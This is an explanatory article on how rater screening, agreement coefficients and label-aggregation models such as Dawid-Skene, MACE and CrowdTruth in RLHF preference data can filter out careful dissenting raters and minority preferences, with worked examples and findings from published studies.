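# How quality control of human preference data removes dissenting raters and minority preferences

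## How preference labels are collected, checked and combined

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. This makes them fluent but does not teach them to answer questions the way people want, so developers train them further. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they chose.

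Raters, the people who judge the answers, often disagree, and some work carelessly. Developers therefore check and clean the judgments before training on them. Much of this cleaning treats agreement with other raters as a sign of quality. This is a reasonable way to find people who click at random, but it may also remove careful raters who often disagree with the others because they have unusual values.

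### From one comparison to a trained model

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, contains a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response covers factors to consider in 356 words, while the other is 53 words long and leaves the choice to personal preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the pair in *Diverging Preferences* to show how people differ in the response length they prefer.

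In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses. Each rater either called a tie or chose one response as slightly or significantly better, and each such judgment is a preference label. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters instead scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two responses' scores gives the preference.

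Large developers employ full-time raters to label preferences, but they also collect labels from users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions because they know the context, though nothing obliges them to choose carefully.

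The developer now has four labels for the necklace question and usually wants one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard step is majority aggregation, which keeps the most common label and discards the rest. The developer then trains a reward model on thousands of labeled pairs. This is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score.

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model. In words, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. In symbols, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two scores:

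$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the model.

The 73% has two possible meanings, and the equation is the same for both. It could mean that 27% of people prefer B, or that everybody prefers A and any given rater gets it wrong 27% of the time.

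In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Raters take no part in this stage, so their opinions about necklaces affect the finished model only through the scores.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who answer a two-way question at random will still agree about half the time. Agreement coefficients correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters who label the same items, is

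$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) provides counts for a worked example in which the two "raters" are programs that flag controversial questions. Out of 7,795 questions, both programs flagged 64 and neither flagged 6,720, so they agreed on 87%. The first program left 98.9% of all questions unflagged, and the second left 86.5% unflagged. If the programs flagged questions independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.989 × 0.865 + 0.011 × 0.135 = 0.857 of the questions. Kappa is therefore (0.870 − 0.857) / (1 − 0.857), or about 0.09.

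So 87% agreement is barely better than chance. The first program flagged only 87 questions, while the second flagged 64 of those and 988 others. The second program is much stricter, and a consistent difference in strictness is enough to bring kappa close to zero, so the low kappa doesn't show that one of the programs was guessing.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters and allows for raters who each see only some of the items, which is the normal situation in paid labelling. It counts disagreement instead of agreement:

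$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if labels were matched to items at random. The analyst can also give some disagreements more weight than others, so that scores of 1 and 5 count as further apart than scores of 4 and 5. Weighted kappa also allows this. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so low agreement is common in preference data.

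### Why raters disagree

A low coefficient gives no reason for the disagreement, and there are at least five.

Raters sometimes misread a response, press the wrong button or overlook a factual error. Spam raters answer without attending to the task. Kraus and Kroll surveyed 86 people about which questions call for a subjective or value-based answer, and excluded the six who failed the attention check.

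A third cause of disagreement is unclear instructions, which are the task designer's fault. If the guidelines do not mention how to treat a polite refusal, one rater will reward it and another will punish it. Better guidelines help, but coders can agree closely while using a scheme that groups very different things together. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sought high agreement between coders when sorting television programmes by violence. They achieved it with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

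Raters may also read the same criterion differently even when the instructions look clear. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater may be consistent, so asking the same question twice will not reveal the difference. Prompts can also be ambiguous. When a HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described itself as a server and the other produced a command line.

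Finally, raters hold different values. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejects the idea and the other lists some methods, and two raters who fully understand the question can still choose differently. Differences in taste, such as a preference for short answers, belong in the same category because the rater has made no mistake and would probably make the same choice next week.

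Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed pairs from both datasets and allowed several causes of disagreement per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, which some raters catch and others miss or forgive, in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference and not from rater error. They are probably right about the direction, but the percentages are rough. Three of the authors did the final sorting, on 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (kappa just under 0.6). A difference in length also doesn't rule out a careless click by a rater.

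A rater who is attentive and understands the task but has no opinion fits none of the five causes well. Ghafouri and colleagues draw here on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many survey respondents gave essentially random answers when an interviewer repeated a question months later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they worry that on value-laden questions a rater may make up an answer on the spot because the form requires one.

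Quality control has difficulty telling these cases apart because each appears in the data as a label that differs from the others. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) proposes separating random variation from systematic variation, which is the only kind a model can learn. This separates most slips from most value differences, but it works less well for spam, since a rater who always clicks the left-hand response is entirely systematic. Some researchers have looked for evidence outside the labels. The dataset behind *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how raters read the responses. In that dataset, reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement, so inattention was not an obvious explanation, though it may well matter elsewhere.

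### Where a judgment can drop out

Suppose three of the four raters prefer the short necklace answer and one prefers the long one. The fourth rater's judgment can disappear at four points.

The first filter comes before any labelling, when the developer selects raters. Kraus and Kroll limited their survey to fluent English speakers with an undergraduate degree who lived in one of six countries. They had a good reason, since they wanted respondents to match the users of a particular product, but the survey could not record disagreement from anyone it excluded.

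The developer may then score the raters and remove those who do badly. Some developers use gold questions, which are test items with answers fixed in advance. Others compare raters with one another, or compute a competence score, which is an estimate of how often a rater gives the answer that a statistical model infers to be correct. Chatbot users write their own questions, so they never see test items. For these users, Cai and Li generate the two responses with two models, one stronger than the other. They expect attentive users to favour the stronger model and casual users to pick either about equally often. They use each user's choices to estimate an attentiveness level between 0 and 1, and keep only the labels of users above a threshold.

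The main version of the method assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model at the same rate. If a user reads everything carefully but steadily prefers the weaker model, perhaps because it is brief, their best-fitting attentiveness is therefore zero, the same as for someone who tosses a coin. Cai and Li suggest grouping users into clusters when preferences or topics differ, which might reduce the problem.

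If the fourth rater passes this check, the developer may drop the necklace question itself, which also removes the three majority labels. Developers can treat low agreement on an item as a sign that it is too hard or too ambiguous to train on. The original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement.

The last step is merging the labels. If three raters prefer the short answer and one disagrees, a majority vote records only a win for the short answer, just as it would for a unanimous panel. Discussion among the raters or a decision by an additional rater is gentler, but also produces a single label. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models serve differing human values, object mainly to this step. However, the three earlier steps may already have limited which judgments are left to merge.

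### What published research reports

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide the best available count of these practices in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a survey of research on natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. They searched titles and abstracts from the main conferences and the journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics, from 2018 to 2025, for terms such as "human evaluation". They found 1,995 candidate papers, of which 1,603 described labelling by people that they could analyse. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details of all 2,667 labelling tasks in those papers. The counts below are of tasks, not papers, because one paper can contain several tasks with different rules.

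| Practice reported | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or quality control after collection | 669 | 25% |
| Screening of crowdworkers beforehand | 527 | 20% |
| Majority vote | 336 | 13% |
| Soft labels, which keep the share of raters behind each answer | 14 | 0.5% |
| No stated way of resolving disagreement | 2,030 | 76% |

Majority voting appears 24 times as often as soft labels, a gap too large for a few coding mistakes to explain. The figure for filtering is less certain. It includes attention checks and gold questions, so it is not a count of filters based on agreement, and two human coders who judged the same tasks reached an alpha of only 0.194 on this category. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute low scores of this kind to vague descriptions in the papers. The last row also covers tasks with a single rater or a simple average, and some authors may have taken steps they did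 not report.

Only 353 of the tasks asked for preferences or other comparisons. The survey therefore describes common practice in language research in general, including tasks such as marking names in a text, where a single correct answer often exists. It does not cover the labelling that companies do privately for their own products.

### What human preference data is for in 2026

Developers now do part of this training without human judgments. Where a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem, the check can supply the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning uses only prompts of this type, so it needs no reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model for which programs check the answers they can, and a reward model trained on curated preference pairs scores the rest.

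*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains its reward model for stories partly on human preference labels. Human votes can also be used to test an automatic judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the reference judge agreed with labels from human votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning and states that chats may enter training when users press the feedback buttons. Anthropic does not disclose how much of the preference data comes from people.

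Human labels seem to matter most on questions whose answers no program can check, and careful people often disagree on these questions. Decisions about which raters to exclude can also affect later projects. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human labels and took its rewards from a publicly available reward model, so any views lost when that model's training data was prepared are also missing from Rufus-Air's rewards.

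## Scoring raters by how far they agree with others

Ten raters each judge the same 100 pairs of responses, answering yes or no to whether response A is better than response B. All ten read carefully and never click the wrong button. Eight share one view of what makes a good answer, and two share another. Both views lead to the same choice on 70 pairs, perhaps because one response is plainly wrong. On the other 30, the contested items, the eight give one answer and the two give the opposite. Yes and no are equally common throughout.

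None of the ten raters here is careless, so a perfect check would pass them all. But the usual methods score the two dissenting raters lower than the other eight, often low enough to remove them.

### Screening against the developer's own labels

Some developers test raters before giving them any paid work. OpenAI did so for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria. The first was how often a candidate agreed with the researchers' labels of prompts and responses as sensitive or not, where "sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgmental text. The second was how closely the candidate's rankings of several responses matched the researchers' own. For the third, candidates wrote responses to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the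 responses from 1 to 7. For the fourth, candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for 75% agreement on each of the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but these were soft cut-offs and they made the final choice by judgment. If the researchers had shared the view of the eight majority raters, the two dissenters would have agreed with the researchers on 70% of items, just below the 75% cut-off.

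The fourth criterion conflicted with scoring candidates by agreement. The researchers wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups, but the law did not let them hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates what they knew about such offence. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) counts combining these criteria as a minor case of self-defeat, meaning that parts of one procedure work against each other. A candidate who knew from experience that a phrase was insulting could lose marks for flagging it if the researchers had missed the insult.

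Meta set a higher threshold for Llama 2, a language model it released the following year. According to *Llama 2* (2023), members of the team graded and ranked responses in 31 test questions, and a candidate had to agree with the team's preferences on more than 26 of them. A rater who matches the team 70% of the time has about a 2% chance of passing.

Selecting raters for agreement may not produce a better model. In an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with the researchers on about 73% of comparisons, where random clicking would give 50%. The researchers found that leaving out raters who agreed with them less often did not help. This is a single result about summaries, but it suggests that these raters still supplied useful labels.

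By contrast, Coyne recounts that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with models, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. These accounts are all several years old. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information about how OpenAI selected raters for GPT-4 and later work.

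### Gold questions with a value judgment for an answer

Once raters are at work, a developer can mix gold questions, which have a fixed answer, in with the ordinary ones. A gold question about a fact is hard to object to, because someone who says that an article about Paris is about Rome probably isn't reading it. Gold questions are harder to defend when the fixed answer is an opinion.

*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) describes in unusual detail an IBM project that used both sorts. The team collected about 6,300 short arguments on topics such as vegetarianism and online shopping, and had 15 to 17 raters judge each argument or pair of arguments. At least a fifth of each rater's judgments were on gold questions. The team removed any rater who failed more than a set share of these and ignored all of that rater's judgments.

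In one task, raters said whether an argument was good enough to recommend to a friend who was preparing a speech. Toledo and colleagues thought this too subjective to test, so they tested raters only on whether the argument was for or against the topic. In the other task, raters compared two arguments, and the gold questions tested that comparison. In later rounds, the team made gold questions from pairs on which at least 90% of earlier raters had agreed, so a rater who failed one had disagreed with that majority.

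The 90% rule protects large minorities better than small ones. On a panel of 16, a pair qualifies as gold with one dissenter (94% agreement) but not with two (88%). If one rater in ten holds a dissenting view, a randomly drawn panel of 16 has at most one such rater about half the time, so roughly half of the pairs on which this view matters could become gold questions with the majority's answer. For a view held by one rater in five, the figure is about 14%.

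Toledo and colleagues had good reason to test raters by their agreement with earlier raters, because they asked which argument most people would prefer. The answer to that question does not depend on the rater's own taste, and near-unanimity among earlier raters is decent evidence of what it is. The same reasoning would not justify the test if a developer asked raters which response they themselves prefer.

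### Average agreement with a cut-off

An analyst can also compare raters with one another instead of with gold answers. The analyst usually computes Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters, averages each rater's values, and removes anyone whose average falls below a cut-off. Toledo and colleagues used only pairs of raters with at least 50 judgments in common, and calculated a rater's average only if the rater had at least five such pairs. Their cut-off was 0.35 for judging whether an argument is for or against the topic, and 0.15 for judging which argument is better. It was sensible to allow more disagreement on the second question, but the method doesn't determine how much more.

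In the ten-rater example, two raters with the same view agree on every item and have a kappa of 1. Two raters with different views agree on 70 items out of 100. Since yes and no are equally common, they would agree on 50 by chance, so their kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Each majority rater has seven colleagues with the same view and two with the other, while each minority rater has one and eight:

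$$\text{majority: } \frac{7 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.4}{9} = 0.87 \qquad \text{minority: } \frac{1 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.4}{9} = 0.47$$

A cut-off of 0.6 removes both dissenters, which raises the group's average kappa from 0.79 to a perfect 1. Anyone who saw only these two figures would conclude that the filter had worked very well.

A rater's score here depends on how many others share their view and on how many items are contested. If the group had contained five raters of each kind, a dissenter who gave the same 100 answers would have scored 0.67 and stayed. With two dissenters in ten, both pass a cut-off of 0.6 as long as no more than 22 of the 100 items are contested. A developer could test the rule on mostly factual questions, find it harmless, and then remove the same two raters on a batch of questions about values.

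Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that removing the rater who agrees least always raises the agreement among those who remain, however good that rater's work was. There is also no natural place to stop, so an analyst could keep removing raters until only one was left.

### Dawid-Skene error rates

Average kappa gives every other rater's opinion equal weight, including those of raters who click at random. A statistical model can do better by estimating the right answers and the raters' reliability together. The standard model comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when nobody had the true answers.

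Their model starts from an account of how the labels came about. Each item $j$ has one true answer, which nobody sees, and a share $p_c$ of all items has the true answer $c$. Each rater $w$ has a fixed table of error rates, in which $e_w[k, c]$ is the probability that the rater answers $k$ when the truth is $c$. Once the truth is given, raters answer independently of one another. The probability of all the labels $y_j^w$ on item $j$ is then

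$$P(\text{labels on item } j) = \sum_c p_c \prod_w e_w[y_j^w, c]$$

The model assumes one true answer per item, since each item has a single $c$ that is the same for every rater. It cannot represent an answer that is right for one rater and wrong for another.

Toloka's *DawidSkene* program uses a method called expectation-maximisation (EM), which its documentation describes as two steps. The E-step uses the current error tables to calculate how likely each answer is to be the true one. The M-step uses those probabilities to recompute the error tables. The program repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

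Suppose the analyst starts the ten-rater example from the vote shares, so that the majority's answer to a contested item has an 80% probability of being true. The first M-step credits each majority rater with 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 94 correct answers and each dissenter with 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 76. In the next E-step, eight raters who are right 94% of the time outvote two who are right 76% of the time. The odds in favour of the majority's answer are

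$$\left(\frac{0.94}{0.06}\right)^8 \times \left(\frac{0.24}{0.76}\right)^2 \approx 360 \text{ million to one}$$

After one round, the majority answer in an 8 to 2 split has an estimated probability close to 1. The next M-step lowers the dissenters' estimated accuracy to 70% and raises the others' to 100%, and the estimates stay at those values in later rounds.

The labels suggest that the dissenters are not just careless. Two careless raters who each missed 30 items at random would miss about nine of the same ones. The dissenters miss exactly the same 30, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in $10^{25}$. But the model assumes that raters' answers are independent given the true label, so it treats the overlap as chance.

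Error tables preserve more detail than a kappa. For example, dissenters who are stricter about harmful content might label as harmful every response that the consensus calls harmful, and also 60% of those it calls harmless. The table would show that all their supposed errors run in one direction, which looks more like a different standard than carelessness. But an analyst has to examine the table to see this, and *Deep learning from crowds* notes that Ipeirotis and colleagues (2010) reduced the error rates to a single quality score per worker, for use in pruning the worst workers.

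### MACE and competence scores

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) produces a single number from the start. Hovy and colleagues built it to catch people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who clicked quickly to maximise their pay. Like the Dawid-Skene model, it begins with one hidden true answer per item. It then supposes that a rater does one of two things on each item:

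- With probability $c$, the rater's competence score, the rater tries and copies down the true answer.
- With probability $1 - c$, the rater spams. The answer then comes from a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option, and has nothing to do with the item.

Hovy and colleagues assume that raters who try always get the answer right. They acknowledge that this isn't true of real raters, but they wanted a simple model because a more complex one can fit coincidences in the data. The assumption does little harm when raters make ordinary mistakes, but it fails for dissenting raters because the model can only explain an attentive answer that differs from the truth as spam. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes the assumption by giving each group of raters its own correct answer.

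With eight raters against two, the model takes the majority's answers as the truth, because it then has to explain only two people as part-time spammers instead of eight. Each dissenter matches this "truth" on 70 items. A rater with competence $c$ matches it whenever they try, and half the time when they spam, so

$$0.7 = c + 0.5(1 - c)$$

which gives $c = 0.4$. This is also the score of someone who shares the majority's view but clicks at random 60% of the time.

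The estimation loop shows how a careful rater ends up with such a low score. Suppose everyone starts at 0.8, and the majority's answers are already settled as the truth. The E-step marks a dissenter as spamming on all 30 contested items. It also divides the dissenter's 70 matches with the majority between honest answers and lucky guesses. At a competence of 0.8, a match is a lucky guess with probability 0.1 / 0.9, which adds about eight more items of spam. The M-step then lowers the dissenter's score to 0.62. As the score falls, the model attributes more of the matches to luck, so the next rounds give 0.54 and 0.49, and the score keeps falling towards 0.4. By the end the model attributes 30 of the 70 matches to luck, so dissenters lose credit even for items on which all ten raters agreed.

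Hovy and colleagues run this loop for 50 rounds from each of 100 random starting points and keep the solution that makes the observed labels most probable. Their second version adds a prior belief that raters either try or don't care, with almost nobody in between. With 100 labels per rater, this belief would barely change the dissenters' scores, but it is still an odd description of them, since they tried on every item.

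MACE measures raters' accuracy better than average kappa does on the tasks it was designed for. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three sets of Mechanical Turk labels for which experts had supplied the answers: which meaning a word has in a sentence, whether one statement follows from another, and the order of two events. Competence scores from the second version had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with raters' actual accuracy on all three sets, compared with 0.13, 0.70 and 0.80 for average kappa. The 0.13 comes from the word-meaning task, where nearly everyone correctly chose the same few labels and kappa treated much of this agreement as chance. Hovy and colleagues also tested MACE on artificial data, in which good raters were right 95% of the time and bad ones either clicked at random or always chose the same label. None of the artificial raters held a consistent minority view, so this test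 could not show how MACE would score one who did.

MACE itself does not remove raters. Hovy and colleagues stress that it gives them different weights and so loses no information. Every rater does stay in the dataset, but MACE outputs only one label per item, and on all 30 contested items that label is the majority's. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that some dataset builders have also used the scores to exclude raters, with a threshold they chose by experiment.

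### CrowdTruth's allowance for ambiguous items

Of the methods in common use, CrowdTruth tries hardest to be fair to raters who disagree. In *CrowdTruth 2.0*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) argue that disagreement can come from the rater, an unclear item or a badly designed set of answers. They argue that a score for any one of these should take the other two into account, so that a rater does not lose marks because a sentence was ambiguous.

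For yes/no questions the calculation is fairly simple. Let $s_{ij}(u)$ be 1 if raters $i$ and $j$ give the same answer to item $u$ and 0 if they do not, and let $q_i$ be the quality score of rater $i$. The quality of an item is the share of rater pairs that agree on it, with more weight on pairs of good raters:

$$Q(u) = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} s_{ij}(u)\, q_i q_j}{\sum_{i \neq j} q_i q_j}$$

A rater's quality is the product of two averages: how often the rater agrees with each of the others, and how closely the rater's answer matches everyone else's combined answers, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two answer vectors. Both averages give more weight to items with a high $Q(u)$ to allow for ambiguity. A further weight, for the clarity of each answer option, makes no difference when yes and no are balanced. Every score starts at 1, and the program recalculates all of them in turn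 until they stop changing.

The size of the allowance depends on how evenly the raters split. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives two cases. If 19 of 20 workers choose one label and the last chooses another, the item looks clear and the dissenter receives a heavy penalty. If the workers spread evenly over ten labels, the item looks hopeless and all of them receive small penalties. When all workers have equal weight, 90% of the pairs of workers agree in the first case and 5% in the second.

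An 8 to 2 split is much closer to the first case. In the ten-rater example, 29 of the 45 possible pairs agree on a contested item, so its quality starts at 0.64, against 1 for an item on which everyone agrees. The loop then reduces the allowance for ambiguity. As the dissenters' scores fall, their disagreement counts for less in the item's quality, which rises and settles at about 0.73. The final scores are about 0.95 for a majority rater and 0.62 for a dissenter. Without weighting for ambiguity, they would have been 0.92 and 0.54, so the allowance helps the dissenters a little but leaves most of the gap.

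This is partly because CrowdTruth was designed to detect ambiguous sentences, which confuse everybody to some extent, so the spread of answers is a fair sign of ambiguity. In the example, raters disagree about the contested items without being confused by them. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that the first average, agreement with other individual raters, could help to identify "communities of thought". The dissenters are such a community and agree with each other on all 100 items, but each has only one like-minded rater among the other nine, so their agreement barely raises the average.

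CrowdTruth keeps a graded result for each item instead of a single label. The minority's answer to a contested item gets a share of about 14%, compared with 20% in a plain count of the raters. An analyst who only wants this graded result might find that acceptable. But an analyst who ranks the raters by score and removes those at the bottom, as Fleisig and colleagues do when they test such filters on real spam, would remove the two dissenters first, because they rank last whether or not the allowance has narrowed the gap.

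### What removal teaches raters

These calculations assume that raters keep answering honestly, but people who want to keep a job learn what it rewards. In the IBM project, the system alerted raters when they failed a gold question. Toledo and colleagues regard these alerts as useful feedback on what the task expects. The alerts surely were useful when the question was whether an argument was for or against something, because raters who had been skimming would learn to read more carefully.

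In the comparison task, the lesson of the same alert is instead to predict what the other raters said, which is what raters were instructed to do. If a developer asked for raters' own preferences but issued the same alerts, a dissenting rater would have to choose between answering honestly and getting more work.

Dissenters wouldn't have to misreport many of their preferences to pass the cut-off. If both dissenters in the ten-rater example gave the expected answer on the same eight contested items, their average kappa would rise from 0.47 to 0.61, which is enough to pass. The developer would see agreement improve and could easily conclude that the alerts had made raters more careful. It is unclear how many raters adapt in this way, and some of the improvement after an alert must come from more careful reading. But a developer who looks only at agreement cannot distinguish careful reading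 from adaptation, and raters who adapt will pass any later agreement check.

### When a single right answer is a fair assumption

Whether any of this is a fault depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how a model should behave, because they represent the people it will affect.

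If raters stand in for the designers, gold answers written by the designers are the right test, and disagreement with those answers is an error. The InstructGPT researchers described their work this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". Their screening fitted that aim, even if one dislikes it. Agreement between raters is also a reasonable check when raters supply evidence about a fact. Coyne gives the example of rules that DeepMind asked raters to apply, such as one against offering financial advice. A rater who thinks the rule silly can still say whether a response breaks it.

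Coyne argues that both kinds of check are out of place when raters report what a population prefers or decide on its behalf. A varied population should disagree, so a panel that doesn't disagree has failed to represent it. This argument is right but incomplete, because developers still have to find the raters who click at random, and it doesn't show how.

A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether dissenting raters have different preferences or have made a mistake. Suppose the 100 questions had asked whether a summary gives the date correctly, and two raters had misread the instructions about time zones in the same way. They could have given exactly the same answers as the two dissenters. Dawid-Skene would again score them at 70% and MACE at 0.4, but this time the low scores would be justified.

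Most preference labels mix factual judgments with matters of taste, because one response can contain a factual error and have a tone that some people dislike. Coyne's main recommendation is to split the judgment into separate questions and treat each according to its kind. Raters could first say which response is more accurate, and gold questions and agreement checks would apply to that answer. They could then say which response they prefer, with no check. Toledo and colleagues did something close to this in their first task, where a rater could be removed for misreading an argument but not for judging it differently from other raters.

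## What agreement filters remove in practice

The ten-rater example contained no careless raters, so a filter could only do harm. Real groups of raters include people who click without reading, and a filter may be worth using if it removes many of them and few others. To check whether it does, researchers need a dataset in which someone has already identified the spam raters.

Such datasets are rare. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 but could use only two. Most of the others either had no record of spam raters or had lost it. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which were among the 22, do not identify spam raters. The best evidence on these filters therefore comes from safety ratings and an opinion survey, not preference labels.

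### Two datasets with known spam raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) includes a set called DICES-350, for which 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and the researchers combined the answers into one verdict of safe, unsure or unsafe. They marked 19 raters (15%) as low quality.

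The second dataset comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), which surveyed 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about pay, privacy and rejected work. Fleisig and colleagues use 16 of the survey's questions, which have a 7-point scale, and count 40 of the workers (19%) as spam raters. These questions ask for the workers' own opinions, so they have no correct answers.

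Neither set of spam labels is certain. For the survey, two researchers checked the compulsory written answers for nonsense, text copied from the question and answers identical to someone else's, without using the numerical ratings. For DICES-350, the researchers looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), who analyse a larger collection that includes these ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, add that the researchers also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often. The researchers then checked the flagged raters by hand. Agreement therefore helped determine who counted as spam in DICES-350, which should make agreement filters look better on this dataset than they are.

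### How many spam raters the filters catch

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters in four ways: by MACE competence score, by CrowdTruth quality score, by average Cohen's kappa with the other raters, and at random. They then removed raters one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. At each step they calculated accuracy, the share of all raters who were either correctly removed as spam or correctly kept as genuine.

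A filter that removes nobody is 85% accurate on DICES-350 and 81% accurate on the survey, because most raters are genuine. Removing a spam rater raises accuracy by the same amount that removing a genuine rater lowers it, so a filter is more accurate than removing nobody only when more than half of the raters it removes are spam raters.

On the survey, none of the methods ever beat the baseline of removing no one. At every cut-off, at least half of the people removed had given genuine answers. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat the baseline at first. This advantage lasted until they had removed about 10% of raters according to the paper's text, or 4% according to a figure caption, so it ended somewhere between the fifth and the twelfth person. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline, as did random removal.

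Accuracy was best when the filters removed only the lowest-ranked 2–4% of raters. On DICES-350 that is at most five people, so even a perfect ranking would leave at least 14 of the 19 spam raters in the data.

Accuracy is a somewhat harsh test because it weights losing a genuine rater and keeping a spam rater equally. A developer checking facts might happily lose two genuine raters to remove one spam rater. But that trade is much worse when the developer wants to know how opinions vary, because the genuine raters an agreement filter removes are not a random selection.

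### What removal does to the answers

Fleisig and colleagues also measured how the remaining answers changed. All three filters generally lowered entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer to an item and highest when the answers are spread evenly over all the options. CrowdTruth lowered it fastest. CrowdTruth also lowered the standard deviation of the labels on both datasets, while kappa and MACE lowered it only on the survey.

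A fall in entropy doesn't prove that a filter has done damage. Random clicking adds variety, so a filter that removed only random clickers would lower entropy too. A better test compares the filtered data with the answers of the genuine raters. For each item, Fleisig and colleagues measured the gap between the average label among the raters who remained and the average among everyone not marked as spam.

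In the survey, this gap barely changed until a filter had removed about 5% of workers (ten people), then grew. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened the gap much faster than kappa or MACE. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing fewer than 5% of raters is best, because beyond that point every filter moves the average away from the genuine average. Removing any raters would cause some of this movement, since an average over fewer people is noisier.

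A filter can also remove people at both ends of the scale without changing the average, so the narrower spread of survey answers is a reason for caution even where the average appears unaffected. Another measure, which compared the full distribution of answers, fluctuated too much on DICES-350 to be conclusive.

### Why a constant answer looks like agreement

Most of the spam raters in both datasets had ordinary scores and an ordinary mix of answers. Those who stood out, most clearly on DICES-350, gave the same answer almost every time rather than answering at random.

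Fleisig and colleagues conclude that spam raters are often less random than genuine ones. This is plausible, since repeatedly clicking one button is the quickest way through a task, but the way spam raters were identified weakens the evidence. The DICES-350 team searched for raters who gave every conversation the same label, so it isn't surprising that some of the people they marked as spam had done so. A spam rater who varied their answers and took long enough would have been harder to find, and might still be among the 104 "genuine" raters.

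The tests with artificial spam raters avoid this problem because the researchers know which raters are spam. In one version the artificial raters answered at random, and in the other they always chose the most common answer in the dataset. All three filters handled random spam well, and their accuracy peaked when the number of people removed equalled the number of spam raters. They did much worse on fixed spam. MACE identified it perfectly on DICES-350, but kappa and CrowdTruth never did better than no filtering, and all three filters failed on the survey.

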